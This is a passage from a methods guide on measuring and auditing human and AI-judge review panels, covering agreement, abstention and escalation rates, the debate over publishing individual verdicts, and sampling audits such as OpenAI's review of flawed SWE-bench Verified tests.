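The larger panel's lead disappears when ties count as failures. The effect is bigger on the question about recognising risk, where the five judges tied on 16 of 82 items. Their accuracy was 68.2% excluding ties and 54.9% counting each tie as a failure. The researchers chose the panel of three partly because it tied less often and cost less to run.

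Besides the range, a report on a panel's work should include three rates.

Agreement between reviewers is best recorded before discussion or adjudication, because afterwards it is high by design. Im and a colleague, for example, settled all 80 of their disputed answers.

The team should report the abstention rate and the reasons for abstaining. It should give the rate per verdict and per output, because the two can differ widely. If three reviewers each judge the same 100 outputs and abstain 24 times in total, they abstain on 8% of verdicts. If every abstention falls on a different output, 24% of outputs lack a full set of verdicts.

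**The escalation rate** is the share of outputs that went to an adjudicator. As with SafeTutors, it depends on which outputs are counted in the denominator. In *AURA-Eval*, the three annotators all differed on 11 of the 243 items kept, or 4.5%. If the eight dropped items also took up a reviewer's time, the rate is 19 of 251, or 7.6%. A sudden rise in the rate after the criteria are reworded suggests that the new wording is less clear.

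### The case for publishing individual verdicts

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that a team that keeps individual verdicts should also publish them. They use the term "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from people's differing perspectives rather than from mistakes, and they regard preserving it as an end in itself, not just as a way to train better models.

Their example is HelpSteer2, a public collection of ratings of AI answers. It originally contained only the average of several people's scores, which can hide opposing views, but its publishers later added the individual scores. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which Zhang and others found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in HelpSteer2 and one similar collection. Less than a quarter of that disagreement came from simple mistakes, so more than a fifth of all examples divided people for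 other reasons.

Munir and colleagues are more critical of the usual practice, arguing that majority votes silence minorities, especially on questions such as what counts as toxic. In one study they cite, changing the mix of people whose labels counted altered 14% of toxicity decisions. In another, students labelling tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago saw less aggression than members of those communities did. A researcher who has only majority labels can't check for either effect.

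The review is better evidence that many researchers worry about this problem than of how often the problem changes a label. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "perspectivis*", which favour papers that already share the review's outlook.

The paper also finds that workers on online marketplaces guess what the requester wants, because they report that a requester may refuse to pay for answers that depart from the instructions. Agreement among their individual verdicts would then come from the payment rules, which complicates the case for publishing those verdicts. A team that does publish them should include its rules on pay and rejected work.

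### Objections to publication

If a hospital's panel contains one pharmacist, anyone who works there can identify that person's verdicts. Publishing reviewers' backgrounds increases this risk, although Xu and colleagues want teams to collect this information so that others can see whose views are missing. Teams can protect reviewers by giving each one a random code. Changing the code for every output protects them better, but then nobody can tell whether one reviewer is consistently strict. Teams can also merge small groups into larger ones, but this hides the minority views that publication was supposed to preserve.

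The team should tell reviewers before they start what it will publish. If individual verdicts would identify reviewers, the team can publish only the vote count for each output, such as two to one, and let researchers apply to see the individual verdicts. Written reasons need particular care because people mention their jobs and experiences in them.

Recording disagreement can preserve errors as if they were opinions. The reviewer who accepted the ibuprofen answer may have a considered view about warnings, or may have skimmed the text. The two cases look the same in a published file, so a model trained on it could learn a mistake as a minority view.

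Xu and colleagues concede that separating errors from real differences remains difficult, as one of their examples shows. A hundred people read that technological advances generally come in waves, then judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two said yes, 17 said that it might or might not, and one said that the two statements contradict each other. The 17 have a reasonable case, since electronics could be an exception to a general rule. The one answer of "contradiction" is probably a mistake, but the counts alone don't prove it.

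Reviewers' reasons help to sort such cases, but they don't settle all of them in the research that Xu and colleagues cite. The team can also show reviewers the final label, ask them to mark their own slips, and publish each correction beside the original verdict.

Most people who download a set of labels want one label per output. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue a single binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. A team can do the same by publishing the final labels in one file and the individual verdicts in another, so that people who need one answer can use the first file alone.

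This meets the last objection almost completely. To address the objection about errors, the published file should include reasons and corrections. Publishing only a majority label is a poor answer, because that label can also be wrong and gives readers no sign of doubt. Privacy is the objection most likely to justify withholding verdicts. Cost matters more for a team that would have to recruit extra reviewers than for one that already has several verdicts per output and only has to prepare the file.

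### Three ways to audit the labels

A complete record allows others to trace a label, but the label may still be wrong. Three kinds of check look for different faults.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Give reviewers some of the same outputs again | Slips and unsettled judgements | A mistake that the reviewer makes every time |
| Mix in outputs with known answers | Faults that a reviewer overlooks, and false alarms | Mistakes in the answers themselves, and kinds of fault that nobody planted |
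| Have a second panel judge a random sample | Mistakes that the whole first panel shared | Mistakes that both panels share |

Repeated outputs give a rough estimate of how often a reviewer slips. If someone slips on a share *e* of outputs, and each slip is independent of the last, their two verdicts on an output will differ with probability

2e(1 − e)

A reviewer who slips 8% of the time will contradict themselves on about 15% of repeats, so 3 changed verdicts in 20 don't mean that 15% of the reviewer's verdicts are wrong.

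In *Position*, a paper on the human feedback that developers use to train language models, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that the same person often rated similar prompts inconsistently in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The inconsistency leaned in one direction, so adding more raters would not cancel out the errors. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority view on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

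These effects are large, but a rater who treats similar prompts differently may have noticed a difference that matters. Removing any raters also changes some close votes. A team that tries this on its own labels should also remove the same number of reviewers at random and compare how many majorities change.

How to handle an inconsistent reviewer depends on the output being reviewed. For example, if someone rates a routine greeting very differently on different occasions, Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude those ratings or give them less weight, because there is little in a greeting to have an opinion about. A reviewer who wavers over a hard case may see good reasons on both sides, and may need a way to record that either verdict is defensible.

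The paper also recommends rewording a question without changing its meaning, and showing the options in a different order. If verdicts change with the wording, the team should look at the criteria before blaming the reviewers. None of these checks will catch a reviewer who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the team meant something else, because that reviewer's answers will be consistent.

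### Outputs with known answers

Outputs whose correct labels are already known can expose a consistent misreading, provided that reviewers can't tell which outputs these are. The set needs sound outputs as well as faulty ones, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

Liu and colleagues tested a questionnaire this way before relying on it. They wrote four fictitious tasks, one sound and three with one deliberate defect each, and gave them to two reviewers who didn't know the project. Both reviewers found one of the defects, only one reviewer found another, and neither found the third. Both also reported a fault in the sound task.

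Four tasks, with 28 questions per reviewer, are too few to estimate anyone's error rate, but they showed that the questionnaire wasn't ready. The researchers used the exercise to diagnose problems with the questionnaire and never sent out the version they had planned for real tasks.

### A second panel and a random sample

The sample for the third check has to include unanimous decisions. The second panel shouldn't know the earlier verdicts, and neither should an expert who settles disagreements.

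Suppose a second panel re-examines 60 accepted outputs, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. The true error rate could still be about 5%. If 5% of all accepted outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or a little under one in twenty, which is the usual limit for ruling something out. Among 10,000 accepted outputs, a clean audit of 60 is therefore compatible with almost 500 errors. A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the size of the sample, so a team that wants to rule out an error rate above 1% needs about 300 outputs without a single error. If the 60 contain one error, the upper limit rises to nearly 8%.

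The calculation assumes the auditors notice every error. In the study by Cecil and Freedman, a first-pass reviewer found only 21% of the errors in medical answers. If the auditors did no better, a clean sample of 60 would be compatible with an error rate of about 23% (0.049 / 0.21). Auditors need more time than the first reviewers had, and the team should test them on items with known answers too.

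Many teams will want to check more disputed outputs than a random sample would contain, because errors are more common among them. They can do this if they weight the results afterwards. The human check of the AI judges in *AURA-Eval* worked this way, with unanimous, majority and tied cases all in the sample. The judges' label matched the human reference on 84 of 86 items (98%) where all five had agreed, but on 89 of 140 (64%) where only a majority had.

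The overall accuracy of 76.5% therefore depends on how many difficult cases the researchers put in the sample. If the five judges were unanimous on 80% of a full set of outputs and reached only a majority on the other 20%, their expected accuracy would be 0.8 × 97.7 + 0.2 × 63.6, or about 91%.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

An audit can overturn labels that people have relied on for years. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems for testing AI systems. Automated tests decide whether a solution is correct, and people had screened the problems to remove faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that AI models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

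That comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if the other 362 are all sound. The auditors didn't choose the 138 at random, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest. Auditing only frequent failures also largely misses the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions, because such tests would make a problem look easy.

Reviewers of SWE-bench Verified screened test problems, not AI outputs, so the audit gives no error rate for panels that accept or reject a chatbot's answers. The reviewers' mistakes still affected how outputs were scored, because each correct solution that a flawed test rejected counted against the model.
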